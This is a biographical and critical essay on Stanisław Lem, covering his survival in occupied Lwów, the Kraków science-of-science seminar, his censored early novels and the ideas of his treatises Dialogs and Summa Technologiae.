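# Stanisław Lem: from Lwów medical student to philosopher of technology

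## Lwów, medical school and survival under occupation, 1921–1945

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist and philosopher of technology, best known abroad for the novel *Solaris*. Jonathan Lethem, in the London Review of Books essay *My Year of Reading Lemmishly*, calls him the greatest science fiction writer in a language other than English between Jules Verne and Cixin Liu. Readers also turn to his non-fiction, especially *Summa Technologiae* (1964), in which he reasoned about artificial intelligence, simulated worlds and the redesign of the human body long before engineers worked on them.

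Lem grew up in Lwów, a city that belonged to Austria-Hungary as Lemberg until 1918 and is now Lviv, in western Ukraine. Between the wars it was Polish, and about a third of its people were Jews. In September 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, which had secretly agreed to divide eastern Europe, invaded Poland, and the Red Army took the city. The Germans drove the Soviets out in June 1941. The Soviets returned in 1944, and in 1945 Poland lost Lwów to the Soviet Union. Its Polish inhabitants had to leave or become Soviet citizens, and Lem left at 23.

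### The doctor's son

For decades, almost all that readers knew about Lem's early life came from Lem himself, mainly from *Highcastle* (1966), a childhood memoir that ends in 1939. After his death, two Polish biographers drew on other sources. Agnieszka Gajewska, a literary scholar in Poznań, searched Polish and Ukrainian archives, while the journalist Wojciech Orliński worked more from letters, diaries and people who had known Lem. *Stanisław Lem, Holocaust Survivor* (Wołk, 2018) reviews both their books and sets out what each found.

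Lem's father, Samuel Lehm, was a laryngologist, or throat specialist. He took his medical degree in Lwów in 1909, served as an army doctor in the First World War, and later worked at the university clinic and the Jewish community's hospital (Kierzek 2025, *Samuel Lehm (1879-1954), lwowski laryngolog w oczach swego syna Stanisława Lema*). His wife Sabina came from a poor family in Przemyśl, and Samuel's relatives made her aware of it. The couple regarded themselves as Poles of Jewish origin. Samuel changed the spelling of the surname to the more Polish "Lem", and Orliński reads the choice of "Stanisław" for their only child as a declaration of Polishness. But they had married in a synagogue (Aspen Institute, *Lem, the Stars, and the Holocaust*), and they took an active part in the city's Jewish life.

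The family had six rooms, but Lem had none of his own. He was drawn to his father's library, where he leafed through anatomy and surgery books in German and French when he could barely read. He disliked the plates of flayed muscle and preferred the skeletons. In *Highcastle* he compared the drawings of bones to construction-kit catalogues, which show the separate axles and levers first and then the machines a child can build from them. Another book showed soldiers with disfigured faces and the artificial noses, ears and jaws that doctors had fitted to them. Lem later wrote about redesigning the body, but he said only that the atlases may have appealed to a constructor's interest that developed later.

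Lem's favourite game at secondary school was forging documents. He made passports, permits, diplomas and coded certificates of rank, all issued in an imaginary country. Within a few years his life depended on a forged identity. As an old man he wondered whether he had sensed some danger as a boy, but he could find no sign that he had.

*Highcastle* is accurate about such things but evasive about people. Orliński noticed that Lem described people more precisely the more distant they were from him. Lem gives the surnames of his schoolteachers but only the first names or nicknames of relatives, and he doesn't name his parents. Orliński's explanation is that even Lem's father's first name would have pointed to the family's Jewish origin, which Lem never raised in public in Poland.

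### Engineering refused, medicine instead

Lem finished school in the early summer of 1939 and wanted to become an engineer. He described the Soviet takeover that followed to the critic Stanisław Bereś in their book of interviews *Tako rzecze Lem* (2019), which they began in 1981. He recalled standing at the gate of his house and watching Soviet horsemen, each with a revolver in one hand and a grenade in the other, tell Polish artillerymen to drop their weapons and go. An officer of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, then moved into the family's largest room. The officer wrote poetry, and the requisition order on the door protected the flat from worse.

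Lem passed the entrance examination for the Lwów Polytechnic but was turned down, because the new authorities judged applicants by class and counted the son of a prosperous doctor as bourgeois. His father called on old connections, and with the help of Jakub Parnas, a well-known biochemist, Lem got on to the list of candidates for the Medical Institute. He went without enthusiasm, but the alternative was the Red Army. He told Bereś that he became a student in 1939, but Kierzek and the official site Lem.pl date his studies to 1940–41, which fits better with his having applied to the Polytechnic first.

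He earned top marks in his first year and spent his first stipend on Geissler tubes, gas-filled glass tubes that glow when a current passes through them, for an induction coil he was building at home. When officials called the students in one by one and invited them to join the Komsomol, the communist youth league, Lem put them off by saying that this had long been his dream but that he was not yet mature enough. They let him out by another door, and nothing came of it.

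### The German occupation

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Before the Soviets fled Lwów, the NKVD murdered the political prisoners in its jails, at least 2,464 by the estimate in Gajewska's biography *Wypędzony z Wysokiego Zamku* (2021). The dead included Poles, Ukrainians and Jews. German troops entered on 30 June, and German propaganda blamed the massacre on the Jews. A pogrom began at once. Germans and Ukrainian militiamen, joined by local people, drove Jews through the streets to the prisons, beating them, and forced them to bring up the bodies.

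Lem, aged nineteen, was among the Jews driven into the Brygidki prison. He dictated the fullest account of it to his wife Barbara in the 1980s, and their son later passed it to Gajewska. Lem worked in the cellar, where the stench of the corpses kept the Germans away. Above ground, where prisoners were hauling the dead out through small windows, the beatings were merciless. They stopped for a while when a German propaganda crew arrived with a camera. At about ten in the evening the gates opened and the survivors went home. The Germans had already shot many of the others.

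Lem had told his interviewer Bereś only that he looked into the cellars, found the sight terrible, and preferred to stay out of the spectacle once the film crew came, an account that suggests he was a passer-by.

A second pogrom, in late July, killed his mother's younger brother. By then Jews had to wear an armband with the Star of David. The family lost its flat and moved into an uncle's office on Bernstein Street, in the district the Germans had assigned to Jews. Samuel and Sabina paid generously to get their son a job at Rohstofferfassung, a German salvage firm run by Viktor Kremin. The war economy needed scrap, so the firm's work cards gave some protection from the Gestapo. Its labourers wore a letter R on their clothes, and Jewish workers also wore a green band with the word *Nutzjude*, "useful Jew". Lem cut up wrecked tanks with a welding torch, helped to repair cars and often slept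 in the garage. He also smuggled out gunpowder and ammunition for an underground group whose name he said he never learned.

The cards did not protect anyone for long. A round-up in November 1942 fell hardest on Jews who had trusted their work papers and not hidden. In June 1943 the Germans moved the firm to the Janowska camp and shot most of its workers. Lem had gone into hiding by then, but how and when he did so is the least certain part of the story. He told Bereś that he had sheltered a Jewish acquaintance called Tiktin above the garage for some days. When Tiktin left, Lem feared he would talk under interrogation, so he took papers in the name of Jan Donabidowicz. In the account he dictated to his wife, he dated these papers to autumn 1941 and said they were based on an Armenian baptismal certificate.

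Gajewska doubts several of these details. She found no Donabidowicz in the records of Lwów's Armenian parish, and a rabbi who survived the city's ghetto recalled that "Aryan papers" became common only in the summer of 1942. The Tiktin episode may well have happened, but it cannot have been the reason for Lem's papers, since he needed them with or without a fugitive in the loft. Wołk's later article (2022), *„Ukrywałem przez jakiś czas Żyda”*, takes its title from Lem's remark to Bereś, "I was hiding a Jew for some time", although Lem was himself a Jew in hiding.

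Lem and his parents hid separately, using the family's valuables to pay for it. Lem rented a small room on Zielona Street, joined a lending library, and wrote a science fiction story, *The Man from Mars*, towards the end of the occupation. Nearly all his relatives died, in Lwów or in the gas chambers of Bełżec. According to the Aspen Institute, between 20,000 and 26,000 Jews survived in the whole district of Galicia.

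The front reached the city in 1944. During the street fighting Lem left the cellar because he wanted some beetroot soup, and a German shell burst outside the kitchen. The blast cut his forehead, brought a window frame down on his head and left him with only the handle of his cup. He returned to his medical studies under the second Soviet occupation and finished the academic year in June 1945. In July the family settled in Kraków. Lem.pl and other older accounts date the move to 1946, but both biographers have corrected this to the summer of 1945.

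### What Lem wrote and what the archives hold

In January 1984 *The New Yorker* published Lem's autobiographical essay "Chance and Order", which also appeared as "Reflections on My Life" in his collection *Microworlds* (1984). He wrote it in German, and no Polish version has come out in print. It may be the only place where he mentioned his Jewish identity in print, as Crain (2022) observes in *A Holocaust Survivor's Hardboiled Science Fiction*, and even there he played it down. Two statements in the essay conflict with Gajewska's findings.

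Lem wrote in an essay that he knew his ancestors were Jews but knew "nothing of the Mosaic faith" and "nothing at all of Jewish culture". He said that only the Nazi laws made him aware of his Jewish blood. Gajewska found school certificates showing that he attended classes in Judaism until his final examinations and received very good grades. Lem may have felt as little connection to the religion as he said, but he could not have earned good grades in the subject for years while knowing nothing about it.

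He also wrote, "We succeeded in evading imprisonment in the ghetto." Many summaries of his life still repeat this, but Gajewska places him in the ghetto for a time, and her account is better supported. Her evidence is indirect but comes from several sources: the family's address on Bernstein Street, Barbara Lem's memory of a story about her parents-in-law getting out in a horse cab, and above all Samuel's letters to his nephew, the poet Marian Hemar. From the letters, Gajewska concludes that the family escaped from the ghetto by the autumn of 1942 at the latest. Lem told Bereś that he used to visit the ghetto to urge Jewish acquaintances to flee, which Gajewska takes as a disguised version of his own position, a reasonable inference.

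Lem had good reason to keep quiet. Seweryn Kahane, a relative who had lived with the family for part of the occupation, survived the Germans but died in July 1946, when a mob attacked Jewish survivors in the Polish city of Kielce. Gajewska argues that silence gave Lem a sense of safety, and that events in Poland kept confirming his fears for the rest of his life.

### Dr Rappaport's story

In her first study, *Zagłada i gwiazdy* ("The Holocaust and the Stars", 2016), Gajewska argues more broadly that Lem kept writing about the war in his science fiction novels, through allusions and comparisons hidden behind space travel and invented times. In her reading, the violence tends to surface suddenly, in anecdotes that seem to do nothing for the plot. She argues that he wrote this way because the censors would not pass a plain account and because, having been hunted, he still needed some way to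 voice his terror.

In *His Master's Voice* (1968), a scientist named Rappaport tells a colleague how he once waited to be shot in a prison yard. The building is on fire. A young German officer in a pressed uniform presides over the killing, holding a white handkerchief to his nose. A crew films the dead. At dusk the gate opens, and the last survivors stagger into empty streets without knowing why they are alive. Lem left out the name of Lwów, moved the date from 1941 to 1942 and made Rappaport thirty years old. Otherwise the episode closely follows the account he dictated to his wife, including the camera and the evening release. He dictated that account after publishing the novel, so the two are not fully independent. But the Germans' footage of the pogrom survives, and other witnesses described the same scenes at the prisons.

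Lem himself gave the general idea some support. In the autobiographical essay, which Obirek quotes, he said that he wrote his early novels about the war to expel its weight "like pus", and perhaps also so as not to forget. Those novels, beginning with *Hospital of the Transfiguration*, were realist, so applying the idea to his stories about robots and distant planets requires further argument.

Wołk thinks Gajewska does not supply this argument. He accepts her biographical discoveries and calls her interpretation illuminating but biased. He says she largely ignores earlier scholarship on Lem and offers no theory, psychoanalytic or other, to justify the step from the life to the works. His example of a far-fetched reading is her treatment of *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (1961), a grotesque about an agent lost in a vast military building, as the story of a Jew hiding in a Nazi-occupied country.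 Crain's *Notebook* (2022) reports that she hears an echo in the novel of how a rabbi, Dawid Kahane, hid in the library of Lwów's Greek Catholic archbishop, an experience Lem did not share.

The objection weakens some of her readings far more than others. The Rappaport passage can be compared with a separate testimony, and the details match one by one. The heaps of corpses in *Eden* (1959) are a plausible echo of Brygidki, but many writers of his generation had such images in their heads. *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* offers only a general situation, a man trapped among people he cannot trust, which a reader could also find in Kafka. Wołk did not reject the whole approach, and his 2022 article follows Gajewska in considering Lem as a Polish-Jewish writer.

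### Survival as chance

Lem preferred to explain his survival as luck. He opened "Chance and Order" by asking whether his life was only the result of "long chains of chance" or whether some order, perhaps in his genes, had also shaped it. His first example came from before his birth, in the chaos after the Russian Revolution. Red soldiers in a small Ukrainian city were leading his father, an escaped prisoner of war, to be shot as a class enemy when a Jewish barber from Lwów, who happened to be on the pavement, recognised him. The barber shaved the local commander, so he was able to plead for Lem's father. Lem wrote that his father would have died if the barber had come down that street a minute later.

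He turned the story into comedy in *Odds* (1978), a review of two books by an invented professor, Cezar Kouska. Kouska lists the accidents that had to happen for him to be born, traces each back to earlier ones, and finds his own existence so improbable that he declares the theory of probability false. The joke makes a serious point that any survivor's path looks impossibly unlikely in retrospect, even though some people do survive. Lem's own survival under occupation involved several such accidents, including the guards avoiding the cellar, the film crew arriving and the shell bursting a little too far away.

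Gajewska shows more plainly than Lem did that his survival did not depend on luck alone. His parents bought him the job that kept him alive in 1941 and 1942, and their valuables later paid for his hiding places. Most families in the ghetto had neither the money nor the contacts to do this, and among those that had both, chance decided who survived, and many died. Gajewska credits the American critic N. Katherine Hayles with an early attempt to link Lem's ideas to his broken-off childhood. Hayles saw Lem's writing about his own work as a way of negotiating between chaos and order, and so of regaining some control over his fate. Lem published a full treatise on chance, *The Philosophy of Chance*, in 1968, the same year he published Rappaport's story.

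## The science-of-science seminar and the first novels, 1945–1956

The Lems reached Kraków in the summer of 1945 and had to start over. Lem could have earned quite well as a welder, a trade he had learned during the occupation, and he admits in his recollections on Lem.pl that this tempted him. But the idea of his leaving medicine upset his father, Samuel, so after some hesitation Lem enrolled at the Jagiellonian University.

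Lem completed his medical course and received a certificate, then refused to sit the final examinations. The army was taking newly qualified doctors, and Lem said it took all his friends, who "were to stay in the army forever". He never qualified as a doctor, though SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* and some other reference works wrongly give him an MD.

### A theory of the brain

In his last year of study in Lwów, Lem had been writing a treatise called "Theory of Brain Function". He worked on it "stubbornly and hopelessly", he wrote in a 2001 tribute quoted by Radio Kraków. In Kraków he looked for an authority who could judge it, and someone sent him to Mieczysław Choynowski, who became his teacher. Lem wrote in the same tribute that Choynowski "brought me up", and that without him he would have given in to "red paranoia", meaning communist belief.

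Choynowski (1909–2001) was twelve years older than Lem and hard to place in any one discipline. The fullest account of him is Manturzewska's *Mieczysław Choynowski* (2002), an admiring memoir by a psychologist who had been his deputy. Choynowski studied mathematics in Poznań and architecture in Warsaw, then philosophy, logic and biology at Warsaw University, where the logician Alfred Tarski was one of his teachers. In 1946 he took a doctorate in Kraków with a logical analysis of the definition of science. Manturzewska calls him an extreme rationalist who believed that objective methods could solve many serious social problems, although he accepted that science was only one way of knowing the world. Lem described him as a "demon of activity" and a brutal truth-teller, and thought this was why he had made no career in Poland. According to Wołk, Lem's biographer Orliński sees Choynowski as the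 model for many of the mad scientists in Lem's books.

### How the seminar worked

Choynowski's field was the science of science (*naukoznawstwo*), a Polish speciality that studied science itself, including its methods, history, psychology, social setting and organisation. *The Science of Science (Naukoznawstwo) in Poland* (Kokowski, 2015) traces the Polish word to a 1925 article by the sociologist Florian Znaniecki, and describes a regular seminar on the subject run by the Mianowski Fund, a Warsaw foundation, from 1928. The war gave the subject a practical use. Germany and the Soviet Union had closed every Polish university, and by one estimate the country had lost 30 to 40 per cent of its scholars. Someone had to work out how to train new ones, choose students and restock the libraries.

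The Konwersatorium Naukoznawcze, or science-of-science seminar, started on 20 March 1945 as an offshoot of the society of assistants, the junior staff of the Jagiellonian University. It was a learned society with its own statute and several dozen young researchers as members, among them the logicians Andrzej Grzegorczyk and Roman Suszko. They worked in sections on the theory, methodology and history of science, on psychology, on sociology, on the organisation of science and higher education, and on librarianship and scientific documentation. Professors attended their regular meetings. Looking back at a meeting in 1965, Choynowski said the seminar also had the practical aims of preparing people for research and shaping public opinion about science (Kowalewski 1965).

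The group's monthly journal, *Życie Nauki* ("Life of Science"), first appeared in January 1946 with a subsidy from the Ministry of Education. According to a notice in Życie Nauki (1947), it was meant to be the journal of all Polish researchers and of anyone interested in science and culture. The philosopher Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz wrote in it about what freedom of science means. Ludwik Fleck, a microbiologist who had survived Buchenwald, wrote about the problems of the science of science, which he treated as part of a wider study of "thought-styles". The journal also published texts by a vice-minister of education and by Bolesław Bierut, Poland's communist leader.

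Choynowski also ran a department of foreign books, which dealt directly with publishers and suppliers in Britain, the United States, France, Germany and elsewhere. It supplied recent scientific literature to well over a hundred Polish universities and institutes when the country's bookshops could not. Lem remembered the scheme as incredibly efficient and credited it to Choynowski's hard, unpaid work. The booksellers' association and the Ministry of Education protested, and the authorities forbade Choynowski to continue.

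His other large project was a yearbook of Polish science, *Minerwa Polska*. The seminar collected more than 5,000 detailed questionnaires from leading scholars, each with a list of publications and a handwritten life story. The ministry confiscated them all in 1950, before anyone had analysed them. It said a yearbook might give the enemies of socialism information about Polish scholars. The Academy of Sciences library kept the papers for a time as a "card index of Polish scholars", but Manturzewska could not find out what happened to them after that.

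### Lem among the boxes

Lem was writing for *Życie Nauki* by 1947 and, by the usual dating, was a junior assistant at the seminar from 1948 to 1950. Much of that job was physical work, such as carrying boxes of books that foreign universities had sent for Poland's ruined libraries, so he saw new scientific work before almost anyone else in the country. Most of the books were in English, which he learned by reading them.

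His own pieces were small. The Życie Nauki index for the second half of 1948 lists notes on scientific news from abroad and a handful of book reviews. He covered several books by the French biologist Jean Rostand, the diary of Thomas Edison, a Soviet work on communist education and a study of the outlook of doctors in the Third Reich. It was an unusual education for a man of 26 or 27, who was being paid to read across the sciences and report what mattered in plain Polish. His later treatises depended on the same skill.

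The book that affected him most was *Cybernetics* (1948), by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who coined the name for the study of control, feedback and communication in animals and machines. Ziemian (2025), in *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema*, retells Wiener's own history of the subject, which began with anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the gun has to aim where the aeroplane will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted to solve this problem with feedback, in which a device measures the gap between what it is doing and what it should be doing and corrects itself accordingly. But if each correction overshoots by more than the last, the machine swings more and more violently until it breaks, a fault engineers call hunting.

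Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness made people behave like this. He pointed to intention tremor, in which a patient's hand shakes as it reaches for something. If an arm and a gun could fail in the same way, the same theory might describe both. In 1946 Wiener and Rosenblueth studied a cat's muscles as if they were a servomechanism, measuring how the frequency of the muscles' oscillation changed with the strength of an electrical impulse.

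Many of the early cyberneticists were doctors, physiologists or psychologists, and Ziemian thinks Lem's medical training almost certainly helped draw him to the field. His abandoned attempt at a general theory of the brain must have helped too, since Wiener, a mathematician, treated nervous systems and machines as cases of one thing. Wiener also warned that the new automatic machines would reduce the value of the human brain, at least for simple and repetitive work, as the first industrial revolution had reduced the value of the human hand. Ziemian finds that both men were concerned with when a machine becomes a person and how anyone can defend humane values if a human being is only a machine.

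How much Lem took directly from Wiener is harder to establish. Ziemian, who describes his research as amateur and about a third complete, leaves the question open. *Cybernetics* came out only in 1948, so Lem had at most two years to absorb it at the seminar. Nothing he signed in the journal that year deals with it. The evidence is later, mainly *Dialogs* (1957), his first treatise.

### The Lysenko article

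By then the politics of Polish science had changed. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, denied that genes existed, and his followers attacked standard genetics as a product of "idealist" philosophy. In October 1948 Lysenko's co-worker Ivan Glushchenko lectured on the new biology in Kraków, Warsaw and Wrocław. According to Przystanek Historia's *Polscy biolodzy w czasach łysenkizmu*, the authorities added Lysenkoism to the curriculum at every level that year and soon removed genetics. A 1949 conference in Warsaw officially launched the doctrine, and most of the academics attending supported it.

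Scientific argument had little to do with this success. *Lysenkoist propaganda in Trybuna Ludu*, a study of the party newspaper, found that the paper began publishing articles on the doctrine as soon as the pro-Moscow faction had won control of the party, and stopped when that faction lost power. Kokowski names Wacław Gajewski as the only Polish geneticist who opposed Lysenkoism openly and consistently, and the authorities stopped him from teaching. Stanisław Skowron, a biologist who had sat on the advisory committee of *Życie Nauki* in 1947, became one of the doctrine's promoters.

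Lem told his interviewer Bereś that he had written a sceptical article on Lysenko for *Życie Nauki*, and that the article had led to the journal's closure. Manturzewska accepts this. She writes that the journal was the only Polish periodical that dared to publish doubts about Lysenko's achievements in 1950, at the height of the terror, and that the authorities shut it down for that reason.

Her date is probably wrong. In 1950 the journal moved to Warsaw, where its first article was "Stalin – a New Type of Scholar", and a sceptical piece on Lysenko could hardly have appeared beside that. The article seems more likely to be in the volume for the second half of 1948. None of Lem's signed pieces in that volume concerns Lysenko, but it also contains six unsigned pages on genetics and biology in the Soviet Union, published at the end of the year, just after Glushchenko's tour. This may be Lem's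 article, and leaving it unsigned would have been prudent, but nothing in the index connects it with him.

### Why the seminar closed

Lem's article is a good explanation for the journal's closure, and he was in a position to know. But he is the only witness Manturzewska cites for it, and she gives a different cause for the end of the seminar. Choynowski had begun to study how universities could select students objectively, and what predicted success in each subject, some fifty years before most Polish universities introduced entrance tests. His team used several American tests. The Ministry of Education and the science department of the party's Central Committee judged the research dangerous. Choynowski lost his university post, and the authorities dissolved the seminar.

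According to Kokowski, Choynowski had to give up both the seminar and his plans to turn it into a full research institute at the end of 1949 because his views did not fit Stalinist orthodoxy. Kokowski mentions neither Lem nor the tests when he explains the closure. The seminar's legal position was also weak, since its parent body, the society of assistants, had been dissolved in 1948 and the seminar never obtained official registration of its own.

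The wider pattern supports Kokowski, because it includes scholars and institutions that had not published Lem on Lysenko. A similar circle in Poznań stopped work in 1949. The Mianowski Fund, which had published a volume of essays without mentioning Marx or Stalin, lost most of its state money and merged with another society in 1951. About a thousand scholars lost the right to teach, or their university jobs, in 1950 and 1951. In 1952 the government dissolved all the independent learned societies and gave their property to a new Polish Academy of Sciences.

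The journal's history is also evidence against the idea that Choynowski was simply punished for Lem's article. The title page of Życie Nauki (1949) shows that the ministry was still paying for the journal in the first half of that year, with Choynowski and his deputy Bogusław Leśnodorski as editors. Leśnodorski kept his job after the move to Warsaw, and the journal ran until 1952. Two new periodicals replaced it in 1953. The government wanted a journal on science policy, but under its own control. Lem's article may well have been held against Choynowski, along with the foreign books, the questionnaires and the American tests, but it is unlikely to have decided the matter alone.

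Choynowski was out of work until the neurosurgeon Adam Kunicki risked his own career by hiring him. Choynowski later ran a psychological laboratory in the mental hospital at Kobierzyn, outside Kraków, and imported more than twenty standard psychological tests while the authorities banned their use. Lem had lost his post and his supply of foreign books, and he had no medical licence, but he did have an unpublished novel.

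### A novel the censors would not pass

Lem had been selling fiction and poetry since 1946, when the weekly *Nowy Świat Przygód* ("New World of Adventures") serialised *The Man from Mars*, a story about a robot-like visitor. He published it because he needed money, but it already dealt with the difficulty of making contact with an alien mind, the subject of his best-known novels. It did not come out as a book until 1996. He also published poems and stories in an army magazine, the Marxist *Kuźnica* and, although he was an atheist, the Catholic weekly *Tygodnik Powszechny*.

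*Hospital of the Transfiguration*, which he finished in 1948, was more ambitious and had nothing to do with space. Stefan Trzyniecki, a young Polish doctor, is working in a psychiatric hospital during the occupation when the Germans come to murder the patients. Gajewska reads the hospital as a disguised ghetto and the killing of the patients as a stand-in for the killing of the Jews.

The manuscript conflicted with socialist realism, the official style of the Stalinist years, which required art to show progress towards communism. Lem's novel showed educated people looking on helplessly at a massacre. Every few weeks he took the night train to Warsaw, in the cheapest class, for talks with the publishing house Książka i Wiedza. Its reviewers kept writing reports that called the book counter-revolutionary and decadent, and its editors kept asking for changes while letting him hope that they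 would publish it. Eventually they asked for more volumes to give the work "compositional balance". Lem wrote two in the official style, *Among the Dead* and *Return*. All three volumes came out together in 1955 as *Time Not Lost*, seven years after he had finished the first.

### Science fiction on commission

In 1950, while the novel was held up in Warsaw, Lem stayed at the writers' union house in Zakopane, a resort in the Tatra mountains. He walked to a lake with a man he had met there, and they talked about the lack of Polish science fiction. The man asked whether Lem could write some, and Lem said yes. The man turned out to be Jerzy Pański of the publishing house Czytelnik, and some time later a contract arrived. Lem had no idea what the book would be about, so he wrote "Astronauts" in the space for the title.

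Lem finished *Hospital of the Transfiguration* in 1948, but it did not come out until 1955. *The Astronauts*, which he wrote quickly, came out first, in 1951. It follows an expedition from a united, communist Earth to Venus, whose inhabitants had once planned to wipe out life on Earth. The novel was popular and got Lem into the writers' union.

The two books show what the censors wanted. Socialist realism was hard to satisfy in a story about the recent past, because the author had to find progress in events that many readers remembered as a catastrophe. A novel set in the future could assume that communism had won. Officials also saw science fiction as a way to teach the public about science. Lem could meet the political requirement in the setting and write mainly about rockets, computing machines and unknown worlds.

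Lem wrote *The Man from Mars* before he was censored, so censorship did not give him the idea of writing science fiction. Orliński nevertheless connects censorship with Lem's return to the genre as a novelist, and the dates support this. Lem returned to it when publishers had blocked his serious work and a commission offered him a way into print. Money was also a factor. In 1953 he married Barbara Leśniak, a medical student who became a radiologist. They had no flat, so she went on living with her sister while Lem kept a tiny room with mould on the walls and called himself a "commuting husband".

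In *The Magellanic Cloud* (1955), a crew leaves the solar system from a communist world more than a thousand years in the future. Orliński sees something like the internet and the smartphone in the novel. SF Encyclopedia calls both early novels naive in their utopianism and limited by socialist realism, but also identifies themes that Lem kept for life, including militarism and the threat of global destruction. His private writing from these years was less hopeful, and he read aloud to gatherings of friends satires on Stalinism that no publisher could have printed. He was also developing a comic voice that he could use in print, and his 1954 collection *Sezam* ("Sesame") included the first stories about the space traveller Ijon Tichy.

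From the 1960s Lem refused to let anyone reprint *Among the Dead* and *Return*. He said they were worthless and he had written them only to get *Hospital of the Transfiguration* past the editors, and from 1975 that novel appeared by itself. Orliński suspects another reason, which is that Lem "unveiled himself too much". In *Among the Dead*, people in the street take Trzyniecki for a Jew because of his looks. Someone betrays him to the Germans, who beat him and send him to a death camp, where he is, improbably, the only one of his transport to survive. Another character works for Rohstofferfassung, the salvage firm that had employed Lem himself.

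Ziemian reports a similar case in which Lem never wanted to reissue a story about a robot hiding from people who mean to destroy it. This second case makes Orliński's suspicion more credible but does not refute what Lem said. Lem wrote *Return* to meet the same official demands, and Orliński points to no comparable disclosure in it. Lem could have been embarrassed by the politics of both sequels and also afraid of what one of them revealed.

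## Treatises on technology and international fame, 1956–1981

In October 1956, three years after Stalin's death, Poland's communists brought back Władysław Gomułka, a leader the Stalinists had imprisoned, and censorship eased for a time. Lem could now publish a book about cybernetics, which party ideologists had condemned as a bourgeois pseudo-science. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Lem published seventeen books in the next dozen years, including five science fiction novels and ten partly overlapping story collections.

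He finished the best known, *Solaris*, in 1960 and published it in 1961. A psychologist, Kris Kelvin, arrives at a research station above a planet whose only inhabitant is an ocean that seems to think. The ocean makes living copies of people from the scientists' memories, and Kelvin wakes to find a copy of his dead wife in the room. Generations of scholars have filled the station's library with contradictory theories about the ocean, but nobody learns what, if anything, it wants.

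Lem said in a written interview (Csicsery-Ronay and Lem, 1986) that when he began the novel he did not know the planet would have an ocean. His wife thought the library passages unnecessary, but he kept them. He wrote his treatises the same way, without a plan, and threw away whole drafts he disliked.

### *Dialogs* and the faith in cybernetics

Lem borrowed the two speakers of *Dialogs* (1957) from the philosopher George Berkeley. Hylas is enthusiastic and rather naive, and Philonous corrects him. They begin by discussing whether a man could become immortal if a machine could record his every atom and build an exact copy after his death. Hylas thinks the man would live again. Philonous replies that the copy would be identical to the man without being him, since the machine could also make it while he was still alive. By the sixth dialogue, Philonous proposes a better method, transferring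 a living brain's functions to an artificial network.

The seventh dialogue, the longest, is about economies. At the Kraków seminar Lem had learned how a machine that corrects itself badly can swing further and further from its target, and he saw a related fault in both capitalism and central planning. Under capitalism, supply lags behind demand, which produces booms and slumps. Under central planning, corrections arrive late because reports have to travel from the factory to the centre and orders have to come back. More and more decisions are also left to the people at the top, until they have more to regulate than they can follow. Lem compared this state to a body that had to control its heartbeat and breathing consciously.

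Some critics have treated the rest of the book as camouflage for this attack on socialism. In *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a study of Lem's first two treatises, Majewski (2018) finds it hard to believe that Lem wrote six dialogues about minds and evolution just to smuggle in a seventh. The ending supports Majewski's view, since Philonous predicts that "people will build a better world" and expects a science of society to emerge once information theory has developed the mathematics for it.

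### When science runs out of scientists

Lem wrote his second treatise, *Summa Technologiae*, in 1962 and 1963 and published it in 1964. The title plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*. Lem defined technologies as means of reaching goals that a society has set itself, and goals that nobody had in mind at the start. He compared biological with technological evolution and urged engineers to catch up with nature and then overtake it. He wrote little about society this time. Majewski suggests that he was wary of the censors and had come to think social change much harder to predict than technology, which has to obey the laws of physics.

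On the future of research, Lem argues in the book that science grows exponentially, doubling over roughly equal periods, because each discovery supplies tools and questions for the next. Societies have kept up this growth largely by training more scientists, but the number of scientists cannot exceed the population.

Suppose that one person in a thousand is a scientist, that the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years, and that the population stays the same. After 150 years, or ten doublings, there would be 1,024 times as many scientists, so they would outnumber the whole population. If the population also grew, but more slowly than the number of scientists, the limit would still come, only later. In practice it comes much earlier, because most people have neither the talent nor the wish to do research, and people are also needed for other work, such as growing food.

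Lem called the mass of results that scientists have to keep up with a "megabyte bomb" and thought nobody could master even a single discipline any longer. The Afflictor blog post *Our Society Will Approach An 'Information Barrier'* presents this as a limit of the brain, which evolved for quite different purposes.

At some point, then, research must slow down or machines must take over part of it. Lem thought a slowdown would be dangerous because he believed that only new technology could cure the harm done by the old. The argument assumes a limit to what one scientist can produce. Better instruments and indexes raise that limit and delay the crisis, but they could prevent it only if they did some of the thinking themselves, as Lem proposed.

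### Intellectronics, phantomatics and autoevolution

Intellectronics was Lem's word for the technology of artificial or amplified intelligence. He took the idea of an "intelligence amplifier" from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Such a machine would handle more information than people can, so beyond a certain complexity nobody would understand how it worked. Lem was not much troubled by this, because people also use their brains without knowing how they work.

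He also wanted to automate the making of theories, which he called "information farming". A fertilised egg contains a limited set of instructions and grows into something far more complex. Lem imagined a material system that would similarly start with some scientific information and develop it into theories, while a process like natural selection removed the false ones. Majewski points out that the result would still be only a theory, which somebody would have to read and apply.

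Lem used the word "phantomatics" for technology that creates artificial realities its user cannot tell from the real one. Peripheral phantomatics feeds signals to the senses, while central phantomatics stimulates the brain directly. Lem considered how a user could find out whether he was still inside. Asking someone else would not help, because that person may be part of the illusion and the question would give the machine information it can use. The user's best test is to check something only he knows, such as a fault in an appliance at home. Each user is therefore alone in his world. Lem concluded that if everybody entered such a world, the civilisation would last a single generation.

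Lem argued that a machine could not turn its user into someone else. It could surround a Mr Smith with Napoleon's court, but he would still be Mr Smith and would not know how to behave there. Even direct changes to his brain could not make him Napoleon, because a person's identity also depends on a history and a society that the machine cannot supply.

Majewski reads the whole *Summa* as leading up to autoevolution, humanity's deliberate redesign of its own body and mind. In the last chapter, Lem lampoons evolution as a short-sighted designer, both miserly and extravagant. Engineers could begin by regulating the existing human body and later replace it with a better one. Lem declined to predict much beyond that. In a thousand or a million years, he wrote, the redesigned beings would be so far above us that we could not understand them.

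Scholars disagree about how hopeful this is. Majewski calls it a utopia. Joanna Zylinska, who translated the *Summa* into English, cites the critic Peter Swirski's view that Lem had distanced himself from Enlightenment hopes and was more concerned with the human drive to conflict. Lem's comment in 1965 supports Majewski's reading. He said the book assumed a "maximally rational" kind of person and culture, although he admitted that people in history had rarely behaved so well.

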